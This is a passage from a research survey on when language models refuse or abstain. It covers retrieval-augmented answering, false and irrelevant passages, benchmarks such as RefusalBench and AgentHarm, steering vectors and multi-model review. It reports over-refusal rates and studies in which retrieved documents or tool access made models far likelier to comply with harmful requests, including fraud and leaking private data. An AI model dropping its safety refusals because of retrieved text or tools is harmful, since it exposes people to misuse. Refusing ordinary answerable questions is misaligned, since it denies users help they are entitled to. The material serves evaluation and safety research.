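| None | 36% | 50% | 29% | 86% |
| R-Tuning | 68% | 18% | 46% | 83% |
| Irrelevant only | 27% | 16% | 62% | 79% |
| Helpful only | 0% | 34% | 40% | 83% |
| Both kinds | 0% | 31% | 43% | 82% |
| Combined set | 2% | 30% | 46% | 83% |

R-Tuning nearly doubled how often the model refused questions it knew the answer to. Its overall score still rose from 29% to 46%, because it refused 72% of all questions, including many it should have refused. Training with irrelevant passages did far better, since it reduced both over-refusal and wrong answers. The versions trained only to give right answers never refused, so their lack of over-refusal shows no judgement about when to refuse.

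Every trained version did worse than the original model when given a helpful passage. The "irrelevant only" version did worst, refusing 23% of those questions. It had learned to decide whether to refuse based on its own memory, and it sometimes did so even when the passage contained the answer. The scores in that column count a refusal as correct if the model could not answer from memory, so they give some credit for refusals that the helpful passage had made unnecessary.

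Joren and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned Mistral 3 on examples containing "I don't know". The model refused more often, but it could also give fewer correct answers, and it still gave wrong answers more often than it refused.

### Choosing between memory, documents and refusal

Zhou and colleagues propose making the choice outside the model, by comparing its uncertainty with and without the documents:

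1. Measure the model's uncertainty without documents, *U*₀. A low value suggests that it knows the answer.
2. Measure its uncertainty with the documents, *U*₁, and take the change, Δ*U* = *U*₁ − *U*₀.
3. Use one threshold on *U*₀ and another on Δ*U* to infer the knowledge state, and so whether to answer with the documents or without them.
4. If the question seems to be unknown either way, apply a third threshold and refuse when uncertainty is too high.

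They picked the thresholds by trying many combinations on a separate set of questions. The table compares this method with an ordinary single threshold when all ten passages are irrelevant.

| Model | Good outcomes, single threshold | Good outcomes, combined method | Known questions refused, single threshold | Known questions refused, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44% | 52% | 77% | 28% |
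| Irrelevant only | 67% | 73% | 46% | 18% |
| Helpful only | 68% | 70% | 24% | 11% |

The combined method cuts over-refusal by more than half for every model. However, ignoring the documents was always the right choice in this test, whereas a real system has to recognise when to ignore them. The method also needs confidence estimates for two sets of answers, which roughly doubles the computation. More fundamentally, a convincing false passage can lower uncertainty just as a true one does, and the method would then rely on it.

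### Why other models refuse less with documents

Joren and colleagues found that adding documents made large models refuse less. The share of questions refused fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop is desirable because some documents contained the answer.

Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each set of documents was sufficient to answer its question, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. On Musique, a set of questions that need facts from several passages, 55% of the questions had insufficient documents. The models often answered these questions wrongly when they should have refused. Even with sufficient documents, wrong answers were usually more common than refusals, so better search would not solve the whole problem.

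Joren and colleagues suggest that any supplied text may make a model more confident. This is a plausible explanation for the extra wrong answers, but they didn't measure the change in confidence directly.

The apparent conflict between these results and Qwen's comes mostly from how often each model refused without documents. When documents were added, Qwen went from refusing 3% of questions to 36%, while the larger models went from 34–100% to 19–52%, so the refusal rates with documents are fairly close. Gemini's 100% refusal rate without documents can hardly be a measure of what it knew.

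The passages differ too. Qwen refused more only when every passage was irrelevant, and a single helpful one removed its refusals, which matches the direction Joren and colleagues report. The documents Joren and colleagues used also included many partial answers. For example, one question asks which role an actress played in a sitcom, and the supplied text lists the actresses but not their roles. A model may fill in the missing part from memory or by guessing, and it has less to work from when the passage is irrelevant.

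Over-refusal and wrong answers can also rise together. Qwen refused 36% of the questions it knew and got another 50% wrong, so researchers who measured only refusals or only errors would miss that it was both too cautious and too willing to answer.

The prompt may matter most. Setiawan also tested Qwen2.5-7B, and it answered fewer than 1% of English questions when given five irrelevant passages. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, it answered 64% with ten irrelevant passages. Setiawan told the model to use only the passages and to fill in a form that included "abstain" as an option, which probably explains much of the gap. The language and the questions also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. Still, the results suggest that a refusal rate depends on the model, the prompt and the passages together, and that a designer can't assume a rate measured in one system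 will hold in another.

### Documents with subtler flaws

Real documents can be ambiguous or contradict each other, and a question can assume something that they rule out. *RefusalBench* creates such cases from questions that models can answer:

1. Start with 100 questions that leading models answer correctly from the supplied text.
2. Choose a flaw and one of three intensities, and apply one of 176 written recipes for producing it.
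3. Have several models each write a changed version of the question or text.
4. Have all of those models check each version, and keep only those that every model approves.

There are six flaws: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion or prediction that the facts can't settle. For example, a text might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, or a question might ask for a city's average income when the text gives only two people's salaries. At the lowest of the three intensities, the flaw is minor and the model should still answer, but it should refuse at the other two.

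The benchmark has 1,600 cases with one document each and 1,506 with several. A human expert approved 93% of the sampled single-document cases and 88% of the sampled multi-document cases.

Of more than 30 models, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy on single documents, at 73%, but its accuracy fell to 36% on multiple documents, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47%. These figures understate how often the models avoided wrong answers, because a refusal counts only if the model also names the right flaw. For example, a model gets no credit if it reports missing information when two documents contradict each other.

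Naming the flaw is still useful, because missing information calls for another search and a contradiction calls for a decision about which source to believe. Models tended to use "missing information" as a catch-all, giving it as a quarter of their responses on the single-document set.

In tests with single documents, GPT-4o answered only 4% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. The questions it should have answered all contained a minor flaw, so it would probably refuse fewer ordinary questions. Across models, the rates of missed and needless refusals had a correlation of −0.78, which suggests that the models differed more in how cautious they were than in how well they could tell which questions to refuse.

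Confidence scores were little help. Their calibration error, where 0 is perfect, was between 0.41 and 0.58 for answers and between 0.23 and 0.52 for refusals. More than 73% of responses had the highest possible confidence score, although only 40–69% were right, so a confidence threshold can do little. Adding up to 4,096 reasoning tokens also helped little, raising Claude Sonnet 4's refusal accuracy by less than one point.

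The Refusal Index, which measures how closely a model's refusals match the questions it would get wrong, also varies with the supplied text. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* reports these averages for five models.

| Test | Average Refusal Index | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from memory | 0.48 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Counterfactual text | 0.56 | 0.38–0.70 |
| Inconsistent text | 0.24 | 0.17–0.34 |
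| Text without the answer | 0.32 | 0.12–0.52 |

The two low averages come from mixed sets of questions. Questions about inconsistent text or text without the answer have no right answer to score, so the researchers mixed them half and half with ordinary questions from the memory test. The averages still suggest that models had trouble ranking the two kinds of question together. Mistral Large was an exception, scoring 0.52 on text without the answer compared with 0.50 from memory.

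The high average for counterfactual text means that the questions models refused tended to be ones they would have got wrong. It doesn't mean that models can generally spot false passages, because a model could score well on this measure and still answer most questions about false text incorrectly.

### How much over-refusal good documents cause

Itai and colleagues measured refusals on 54 answerable questions, which require skills such as reading tables and combining documents. They made most of their unanswerable questions by removing the supporting documents from the same 54, and added six with contradictory or cut-off text. Each question exists in Japanese and English, and they instruct the model to say when it can't find support for an answer.

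| Model | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 91% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 21% |

Across both languages, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly handled five more of the 120 unanswerable questions than GPT-5 did, but it also refused 21 more of the 108 answerable ones, a trade few designers would want. Llama-3.1-8B was worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so besides its problem with caution, it had trouble telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

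The sample is small, and each question accounts for almost two percentage points within a single language. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 15% of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37% in English, although the English set is a translation of the Japanese one. Some refusals had little to do with caution. When a long table was split into pieces and shuffled, nearly all models failed to read it, and they often said that the answer was missing. A system that kept the table whole could prevent those refusals without changing the model.

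### A fluent passage with the wrong answer

Setiawan studied what happens when the text contains a clear but false answer. For a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", the original passage names Tami Lynn, and the altered one changes only the name, to Anne Archer. A program made such swaps for 532 questions and placed each false passage among four irrelevant ones.

The study, from August 2026, tested three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters under five policies for abstaining:

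- **No instruction.** The model must answer from the passages, with no guidance on when to abstain.
- **Instruction.** The prompt tells the model to abstain if the passages don't contain enough information.
- **Reasoning.** The model first reasons about whether the passages are sufficient.
- **Memory check.** The model also answers without passages. If it is at least 50% confident in that answer and the two answers differ, the system abstains.
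- **Contradiction check.** A separate model checks whether any passage contradicts the confident answer from memory, and the system abstains if one does.

| Policy | Answered with a false passage | Answered with good passages | Right answers lost with good passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 58% | 92% | 0.2% |
| Instruction | 42% | 79% | – |
| Reasoning | 38% | 79% | 5% |
| Memory check | 13% | 33% | 50% |
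| Contradiction check | 14% | 55% | 31% |

The last column shows the share of questions that the model refused under each of the other policies, out of those it answered correctly from good passages under the plain instruction.

When the answer was missing, the models with the plain instruction answered at most 1% of the questions. With a false passage, they answered 42% on average and 74% in one case. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false name or date and 3% were right. Reasoning about sufficiency made little difference, because the false passage contains enough information to answer and is therefore sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition.

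The prompt also instructed the models to use only the passages, and nothing in the altered passage marked it as false. It is therefore a little unfair to describe their answers as a failure to admit ignorance, although the user still gets the wrong singer.

The memory check catches many false passages but rejects half of the answers that the model would otherwise get right, probably because the models' memory is so unreliable on these questions. Without passages, the models got only 12% of the 532 questions right, so many of the conflicts must be between a wrong memory and a true passage. The check also does nothing when the model has no remembered answer to compare with the passage. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of the multi-step questions without passages, and the policy then fell back on the plain instruction.

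The contradiction check loses fewer right answers, but it fails when the model's memory and the passage contain the same wrong answer. Setiawan offers both checks as ways to diagnose the problem but doesn't recommend using either.

False passages were much more effective on simple questions than on multi-step ones, where a swapped name can break the chain of facts and make the passage look odd. An audit found that 13% of the swaps made no sense, such as replacing an empire with a brewery, but excluding them made the effect slightly larger. The study didn't test large models, so its percentages may not apply to the leading systems of late 2026.

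### Which errors a threshold can fix

A threshold can block a wrong answer only if the answer gets a lower score than the right ones. Missing information often does lower the score, particularly if the system measures it separately. Joren and colleagues combined the model's confidence with a label for whether the documents were sufficient, using logistic regression:

Pr(wrong answer) = 1/(1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*c* + *b*₂*s*))

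Here *c* is the confidence, and *s* is 1 if the documents are sufficient and 0 otherwise. The weights *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ come from questions with known answers, and the system refuses when the predicted chance of error is too high. It can therefore still give a confident answer when the documents are insufficient.

Combining the sufficiency label with confidence beat confidence alone by more than 10 percentage points for Gemma 27B on one dataset, when the system answered only the questions it was surest of. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5 points when it answered about 70% of the questions. On Musique, where Gemma got only 18% of the questions right, the label's fitted weight was zero, so it added nothing.

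Thresholds can also reduce over-refusal caused by irrelevant passages, but this requires comparing the model's answers with and without documents. With a single threshold applied to its answers with documents, Qwen refused 77% of the questions it knew the answer to. For a model that is too cautious in general, such as GPT-4o on *RefusalBench*, a designer can loosen the prompt or lower the threshold, though this usually leads to more wrong answers.

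False passages can raise the model's confidence score. Repeated samples will agree if they all copy the same false name, and the passage containing it will pass a check for whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question. A stricter threshold would then block true answers as well as false ones, and might block the true ones first. A conformal threshold set on clean documents also loses its guarantee once false documents enter the collection.

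Detecting a false passage requires evidence from outside it, such as its date, the reliability of its source, or other passages on the same point. Setiawan suggests comparing several retrieved passages or running a second, independent search, but didn't test either. A later section covers when to search again and search tools that refuse.

The online shop example shows why memory alone isn't enough to check a retrieved passage. Suppose the search returns only the old returns page, with its 30-day limit. The model learned the same limit in training, so its memory matches the passage, its sampled answers all agree, and both of the two-pass checks approve the refund. If the search had also returned the current page, the system could have compared the dates and chosen the 14-day rule. With only the old page, the shop's best protection is to delete outdated pages from the collection before a customer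 asks.

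## How retrieved text and tools change refusals made for safety

Retrieved documents can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. Developers have mostly designed safety training for plain conversation between a user and a model. A RAG prompt adds passages and an instruction to answer from them, and an agent's prompt also lists tools and often tells the model to use them. A model that has learned to refuse a request in plain conversation may not refuse it inside such a prompt.

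### Harmful questions with safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models. Each model answered them once from memory and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search, which it was supposed to treat as its only source. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each response was unsafe.

Wikipedia has some harmful material, so two models also checked the paragraphs. In 94.7% of cases, they found nothing harmful in any of the five paragraphs. The table gives the share of unsafe responses for seven of the models.

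| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe responses much more common, but such documents were rare. Nine of the 11 models gave more unsafe responses with retrieval than without it even when the retrieved documents were safe, and responses given with safe documents made up 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses with retrieval. The "unsafe" label covers tailored financial advice and political campaigning as well as malware, so many of these responses were probably not dangerous.

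An and colleagues read a sample of the responses and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless facts for a harmful purpose, for example by turning a text on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In other cases it added knowledge from its training that it had withheld when it had no documents. The researchers suspect that summarising sources is too different from the situations in safety training, and that relevant text makes the topic seem acceptable. This is plausible, but the documents and the instructions changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which weakened the refusals.

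In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o-mini and four open models with three to seven billion parameters run their own searches. These are the average refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests.

| | XSTest | SafeArena |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 97% | 84% |
| Wikipedia search | 80% | 63% |
| Wikipedia search, with safety prompt | 85% | 72% |
| Web search | 78% | 61% |
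| Web search, with safety prompt | 86% | 70% |

The web figures come from one of the study's two web agents, and the other did about as well. The safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check its answer afterwards, but this recovered only part of the loss.

In further tests on Llama-3.2-3B, one retrieved document caused most of the drop. Retrieving more documents or searching more accurately made little further difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieval makes the model treat the request as an information-gathering task, or that "retrieve and answer" instructions outweigh safety instructions.

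They also claim that ordinary models with retrieval often behave less safely than "uncensored" models (versions with refusals deliberately disabled) without it. That holds mainly for their tests of social bias. On the two sets of harmful requests, every search agent refused more often than the uncensored version of its model.

Both studies used models from early 2025 or before. Even among those models, the effect was not always large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed when it received safe documents.

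### Is it the topic, the answer or the length?

In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (September 2026), Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the possible causes by choosing which documents each model received. They wrote harmful questions from Wikipedia articles with the help of a Claude model, then tested five open models on 346 of these questions under four conditions: no documents, an article containing the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, or unrelated articles on subjects such as gardening.

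The table shows how often each model's response conveyed the harmful information in the reference answer.

| Model | No documents | Answer in the document | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 26% | 75% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 41% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26% | 91% | 19% | 1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10% | 41% | 13% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16% | 83% | 17% | 2% |

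The risk is greatest when the input contains the answer. Long input alone doesn't seem to weaken safety, since unrelated articles led to the fewest harmful responses.

The condition with documents on the same topic bears most directly on the 2025 findings. For this condition, Indira Saravanan and Fraser also used three safety classifiers and counted a response as harmful if at least two flagged it. By this measure, the documents left the rate of harmful responses about the same or lower for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, and slightly raised Phi's low rate. Only Qwen became clearly more harmful. Its score in the table barely changes because a response can be harmful without matching the reference answer. In one case, Qwen refused outright without documents, but when given documents on the topic, it noted that they lacked the information and then supplied harmful details from memory.

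This effect is weaker than the one An and colleagues reported, and the definition of a safe document may explain part of the difference. They called a document safe if it contained nothing harmful, even if it contained ordinary facts that helped with a harmful answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* kept only questions that the same-topic articles did not answer. Some of the earlier increase may therefore have come from useful facts in harmless text, although neither study tested this. The two studies also used different models.

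The newer study is not evidence about the strongest current systems either. Its models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and several date from 2024. The researchers left out commercial models because sending them these questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. The size of the change in refusals depends on the model, so the safest conclusion is that a developer has to test refusals again with documents in the input.

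### Harmful passages and harmless questions

Retrieval can also cause the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless question. For example, a student might ask how to choose a solvent for a reaction, and the search might return a passage about making a weapon. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RAGRefuse, a benchmark for studying such cases, with 2,970 examples in medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, finance and a general category. Each example combines a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven passages, in a controlled mix of harmless and harmful ones.

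Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions in the test set, while the older Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama rarely refused when every retrieved passage was harmless, and refused more as the number of harmful passages grew. It refused chemistry questions most often.

However, the 53.4% probably includes both safety refusals and abstentions made because the passages lacked an answer. The prompt restricted Llama to the passages. If all of them were harmful, they probably didn't answer the harmless question, so saying so would be a proper abstention under the document test. The judging model had no category for that reply and could have counted it as an over-refusal. The previous section showed that irrelevant passages alone can make a model abstain.

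Maskey and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the model's internal activity as it writes, without retraining it:

1. Collect harmless questions with harmless passages that the model answered, and average its internal activity at one layer.
2. Do the same for harmless questions with harmful passages that it refused.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result, *v*, is a direction that leads from refusing towards answering.
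4. For each new token, replace the activity *h* at that layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the push.

This steering reduced over-refusal from 53.4% to 4.3% for Llama and from 4.7% to zero for Qwen. The researchers chose the layer and strength using part of the test set, so the improvements may be somewhat inflated.

It is much less clear whether the method preserved legitimate refusals. Maskey and colleagues state that it did, but they report no refusal rate for harmful questions after steering. They chose the settings that produced the most direct answers to harmless questions, without penalising answers to harmful ones. Steering also applies to every prompt, regardless of intent. If some of the original refusals were proper abstentions, steering would have turned them into answers that the passages didn't support. A convincing test would report refusal rates for harmful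 and unanswerable questions separately, before and after steering.

### When the model can act

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, September 2026) compares refusals in chat with refusals when a model has tools, using eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The harmful requests come from AgentHarm, a benchmark of agent misuse, and each is presented in several settings. In the chat setting, the model has no tools and must reply in prose. In the tools-visible setting, the model is shown tools that would carry out the request but must still reply in prose. In the action setting, the prompt instructs the model to use the tools.

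| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 79% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 89% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 87% | 78% |

All eight models refused less often when told to act than they did in chat, by 16 to 84 percentage points. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b looked almost equally safe in chat, but one refused far less often than the other when told to act. Just showing the models the tools accounted for 23–62% of the drop. Describing the model as an autonomous assistant without showing it any tools had no consistent effect.

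Rodríguez and colleagues then tested whether the models could still recognise harm when tools were present. They measured how strongly each model's internal activity marked a request as harmful, using a direction learned from chat. With tools, the same direction still separated harmful from harmless requests, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. In chat, most models refused even the requests with the weakest signal, but with tools they usually refused only when the signal was much stronger.

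In the terms used for confidence scores, the models could still discriminate fairly well, but their threshold had moved. This is somewhat encouraging, because developers might be able to use the remaining signal to correct the threshold. The study didn't test a remedy, though, and in seven of the models the two settings rely on partly different groups of neurons, so a correction that works in chat may not work with tools.

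A smaller test used 250 requests to send somebody's private information to a person who shouldn't have it. Seven of the eight models refused significantly less often with tools, and Qwen3-32B's refusal rate fell from 84% to 1%.

Part of the gap could come from measurement. A program checked for tool calls in the action setting, while a model judged the replies in chat, and the prompts were worded slightly differently. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning where they could, although people often run agents with it on. The rates come from single exchanges, and a later section covers how an agent's earlier refusals affect later ones.

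### "I will not", "I have no information" and "I lack the tool"

A model that declines a harmful request may say that it will not help, that it has no information, or that it lacks the necessary tool. Only the first reply is direct evidence of a safety policy. A model that gives either of the others could comply once somebody improves the search or connects the tool.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* shows how retrieved documents change the reason models give for refusing. Without documents, Phi-4 refused on ethical grounds to answer a question about causing fatal car accidents. Given articles about gardening, it replied that the documents contained nothing on the subject. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common when models were given articles on the same topic as the question, and more common still when the articles were unrelated. The low harm rate with unrelated articles is therefore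 partly due to models having nothing to answer from.

Phi-4's second reply doesn't show that it had become willing to help, or what it would do with better documents. There can be several reasons to refuse a request, and a model may mention only one.

Missing tools can distort results on harmless requests too, by making a model look more cautious than it is. In chat, Gemma-4-12B declined 82% of the harmless AgentHarm requests that Rodríguez and colleagues used for comparison, but 45% of all its replies cited only a missing tool or missing access, and 37% mentioned harm. The researchers therefore don't count a reply that cites only a missing tool as a safety refusal.

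Suppose the online shop sends 100 requests for help with refund fraud to two models, each with the same documents and tools.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| "I will not" | 80 | 30 |
| "I have no information" | 3 | 45 |
| "I lack the tool" | 2 | 15 |
| Helps with the fraud | 15 | 10 |
| **All refusals merged** | **85** | **90** |

When all reasons for not helping are counted together, the weak model looks safer, at 90% against 85%. But the weak model either helped or refused on principle in only 40 cases, and it helped in 10 of them, or 25%. The strong model helped in 15 of 95, or 16%. If the shop improves its search and connects the missing tools, and the models treat the remaining requests the same way, the weak model will help with about 25 frauds and the strong one with about 16. The remaining requests may differ from the others, so the shop would have to run the test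 again after the upgrade.

Gemma-7B probably seemed safe with retrieved documents because it read them poorly. In tests by An and colleagues, it ranked second only to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for safety when given documents. But when given harmless questions with passages that contained the answers, it refused 22% and got 43% right, while the other ten models refused at most 5% and got 64–78% right. An and colleagues also conclude that poor reading explains its apparent safety, but they didn't sort its refusals of harmful questions by reason, which would have settled the matter.

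Sorting refusals by reason is unreliable. The judging model in *RAG-Safety-Bench* agreed with human labels about 85% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over replies that said the information was missing and then answered anyway. The human labellers didn't count these as refusals. Some models also refuse without giving a reason, as Llama-3.1-70B did for 71% of the harmful AgentHarm requests in chat.

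Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty by supplying documents that contain the answer, providing the necessary tool, and checking that the model can use both on harmless requests. Any claim by the model that either is missing is then unfounded. *RAG-Safety-Bench* does this for documents. Its five models each answered 82–92% of harmless questions correctly when the passage contained the answer, so poor reading can't explain most of their refusals in the matching harmful condition.

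## How a group of models decides not to answer

A model may fail to detect that it lacks a fact, and it can repeat its mistake when asked to check its own answer. Other models have learned from partly different text, so they might catch an error that the first one misses. In the systems below, several models, or several copies of one model, work on the same question and decide together whether to answer it. A sub-agent that sends its own refusal to a coordinator raises different problems, which the next section covers.

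### Review and challenge

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, proposed two procedures that later studies often use as a baseline. They call one of them cooperation:

1. A model answers the question.
2. Several reviewers comment on the answer. The reviewers can be separate models, or the first model playing experts in different fields. To play an expert, the model writes a short passage about the question from that field's viewpoint, then reviews the answer with the passage in its input.
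3. A judging model reads the comments and accepts or rejects the answer. If it rejects the answer, the system abstains.

The other procedure is competition:

1. A model answers the question.
2. Other models write alternative answers, each with a passage of text to support it.
3. The first model answers the question again, once with each passage in its input.
4. The system abstains if the answer changes in most of these attempts.

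Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and a competing model generates a paragraph supporting Sydney. The competition method relies on the assumption that a model with reliable knowledge of the answer will keep answering Canberra. This is a harsh test, since Setiawan's experiments showed that one fluent false passage can easily mislead a small model.

Feng and colleagues tested both procedures with Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT on four sets of questions. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, one of the two procedures had the highest accuracy on the questions it attempted. They also report gains of up to 19.3% in abstain accuracy, which counts both right answers and proper refusals.

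The paper doesn't list how many questions each method answered, but its scores are enough to calculate the share. That share is *e*/(2*a* − 1), where *a* is the accuracy among attempted answers and *e* is the share of all questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly. The table applies this formula to ChatGPT on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Method | Answered | Accuracy among attempted | Refusal precision | Refusal recall | Abstain accuracy |
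|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on token probability | 77% | 77% | 52% | 41% | 72% |
| Cooperation, ChatGPT in several roles | 64% | 84% | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| Cooperation, separate models | 65% | 78% | 44% | 52% | 66% |
| Competition | 34% | 95% | 42% | 94% | 60% |

Competition caught nearly all of ChatGPT's wrong answers, but it also rejected more than half of its right ones. If ChatGPT had never abstained, its abstain accuracy would have been about 70%, higher than with either competition or review by separate models. Competition suits tasks in which a wrong answer is far worse than a refusal, and Feng and colleagues recommend it for such tasks.

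Competition also refused most often on questions that a model should always refuse, such as ambiguous ones and ones about elections held after its training. That test contains no answerable questions, so any method that refuses a lot scores well on it. The test also showed a bias, with models more willing to assume the results of future elections in Africa and Asia than elsewhere.

Separate reviewers helped the two weaker models. On MMLU, they raised abstain accuracy from 56% under self-review to 71% for Mistral-7B, and from 55% to 68% for LLaMA2-70B. ChatGPT did better when it reviewed itself, which fits poorly with one of the paper's main arguments, that a few small models could cheaply supervise a very large one.

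### A verifier that can block an answer

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested a simpler form of review on questions about images and documents. One copy of a model, the reasoner, answers and explains its answer. Another, the verifier, approves the answer or replaces it with "I don't know". In a longer version, the verifier can also ask for a revision, for up to three rounds. The verifier does the same job as the reviewers and judge in the procedures of Feng and colleagues, though the study doesn't test those procedures directly.

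The benchmark has 2,079 questions. The researchers made about half of them unanswerable with changes such as masking part of a picture, hiding a page or adding a contradictory caption. The table covers the 1,526 questions about long documents. Each cell gives the share of answerable questions answered correctly, then the share of unanswerable questions refused.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen 2.5-32B-VL |
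|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary prompt | 67% / 17% | 63% / 2% | 58% / 4% |
| One model, strict prompt | 65% / 71% | 61% / 54% | 60% / 38% |
| Reasoner and verifier, one pass | 46% / 85% | 56% / 69% | 45% / 64% |
| Reasoner and verifier, up to three rounds | 46% / 83% | 60% / 49% | 50% / 59% |

The verifier greatly increased proper refusals, but so did a strict prompt that stated the consequences of wrong answers. For Claude, the prompt produced most of the improvement and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 3 points, compared with 21 for the verifier.

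Madhusudhan and colleagues also compute a single score for each system, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the document questions, each model's best score was slightly higher alone than with a verifier (0.43 against 0.38 for Claude). On the image questions, a verifier raised GPT-5's score from 0.20 to 0.28 and lowered Qwen's from 0.11 to about zero. Claude's score rose from 0.26 to 0.29 with a verifier, but it reached 0.33 alone when a prompt told it to reason, before answering, about whether the evidence was available.

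More rounds of discussion mostly didn't help. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is poor calibration rather than too little reasoning, and that better training would help more than extra agents. The first claim fits their results well, but the second is still a conjecture because they didn't train any models.

### One model, several angles

Reviewers are only useful if they bring up something that the first answer missed. Aspect-based causal abstention, which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, tries to get this variety out of a single model. Asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is, several leading models of 2025 answered "Quasimodo", the character in Victor Hugo's novel. When a prompt directed them to written records, they gave other answers. The method looks for such angles, or "aspects", before it commits to an answer:

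1. One copy of the model proposes aspects of the question and another criticises them. They also agree on a weight for each aspect. For a question about the most popular sport in Japan in 2001, they settled on participation (0.6) and viewing figures (0.4).
2. The model writes two lines of reasoning for each aspect and samples four answers from them.
3. A formula turns the probabilities of those answers into a trust score for the aspect.
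4. The system represents each aspect's best answer as a vector, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and measures how far these vectors point away from their weighted average. The weights combine the agreed weight with the trust score.
5. If the average angle is above 0.5 radians (about 29°), the system abstains because its knowledge conflicts. If the average vector is close to that of phrases like "I don't know", it abstains because it knows too little. Otherwise it combines the answers.

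The trust score is the "causal" part of the method:

τ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ μⱼ + (1/*N*) Σₗ (*a*ₗ − μₗ)/*p*ₗ

*p*ⱼ is the share of the *N* answers that came from line of reasoning *j*, and μⱼ is the average score of those answers. In the second sum, *a*ₗ is the score of a single answer, and μₗ and *p*ₗ are the average and share for the line of reasoning that produced it. With these definitions, the second sum, which is meant to correct for bias, is always zero, because the scores within each line of reasoning deviate from their average by amounts that add up to zero. The formula therefore reduces to the plain average of the answer scores. The method may still work well, but its success would come from asking the question in several ways and would be little evidence for the causal theory.

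With GPT-4.1, the method had higher overall accuracy (right answers plus proper refusals) than a cooperative system of three reviewers and a chair, modelled on that of Feng and colleagues. It scored 91% against 84% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 70% against 69% on a version of MMLU with unanswerable questions. However, the cooperative system declined more of the unanswerable MMLU questions, 63% compared with 52%.

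Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because some of the published figures are inconsistent. For example, the paper reports an overall accuracy of 72% for the cooperative system with Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA. But it also reports that the system got 51% of the answerable questions right and refused 95% of the unanswerable ones, which make up a tenth of the set. Those rates give an overall accuracy of about 56%.

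Nguyen and colleagues also used another model to look for the causes of the method's errors. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4.1 failed to abstain 209 times. In 170 of those cases, it reached the same wrong answer from every aspect it considered, with no contradictions between aspects and no expressions of doubt.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose three models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong on the same question is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

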